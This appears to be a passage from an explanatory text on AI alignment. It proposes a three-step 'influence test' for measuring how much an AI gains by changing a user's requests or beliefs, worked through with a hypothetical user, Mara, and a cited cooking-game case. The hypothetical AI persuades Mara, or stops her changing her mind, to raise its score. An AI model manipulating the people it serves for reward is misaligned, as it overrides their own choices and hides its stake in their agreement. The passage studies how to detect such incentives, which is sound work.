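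### The influence test

We can check any definition of alignment for rewards for influence in three steps.

1. Name exactly what determines the AI's score. This includes who judges, when they judge and how long the AI's task lasts. "Mara's satisfaction" is too vague, but "the sum of her daily ratings over five days" is precise enough. If the definition doesn't use a score, as with non-dominance, count the options that it permits.
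2. List what the AI can change about the person. The list should include her requests, her beliefs, her mood when she judges, the options she knows about and what she considers good help. It should also include changes that the AI could prevent.
3. For each item, compare the best score the AI can get if it changes the person with the best score it can get if that item develops as it would have without the AI. The difference is the reward for influence.

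In Mara's example, the daily scores depend on her current request, which the AI can change. The best total is 40 if the AI changes her request and 20 if it doesn't, so the reward for influence is 20. If her original request determines all five scores, persuading her and spending four days on CV work totals only 4, while searching totals 20, so the AI gains nothing by persuading her.

That second definition may still reward the AI for keeping her as she is. Suppose Mara would change her mind on her own after two days and tell the AI to work on her CV. Measured against her original request, the AI would score 4 on each of the first two days and 1 on each of the other three, for a total of 11. If it could prevent her from changing her mind without losing any time, it would score 20, which is 9 more.

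Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a cooking game. The player likes delivering dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial reward may keep the player away from the onions to prevent that change in preference.

Repeating the comparison for tasks of different lengths is useful, because persuading Mara earns nothing in a one-day task but 10 rather than 8 in a two-day task. If she will use the assistant for years, the designer also has to consider slow influence that a five-day test would miss.

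A difference of zero doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave her alone. It might choose persuasion to break a tie, as in the example with schedules, or influence her as a side effect of something else. So we should also compare how Mara would change if the AI followed its best plan with how she would change if it did nothing.

A positive difference doesn't prove that the influence is bad, either. The trainer gains by nudging Diana, but she may be glad that it does. Someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable, preferably before the AI can affect the answer. They could start by telling the person what the AI stands to gain. Mara might well agree to work on her CV first, but she should know that her agreement would double the AI's score.
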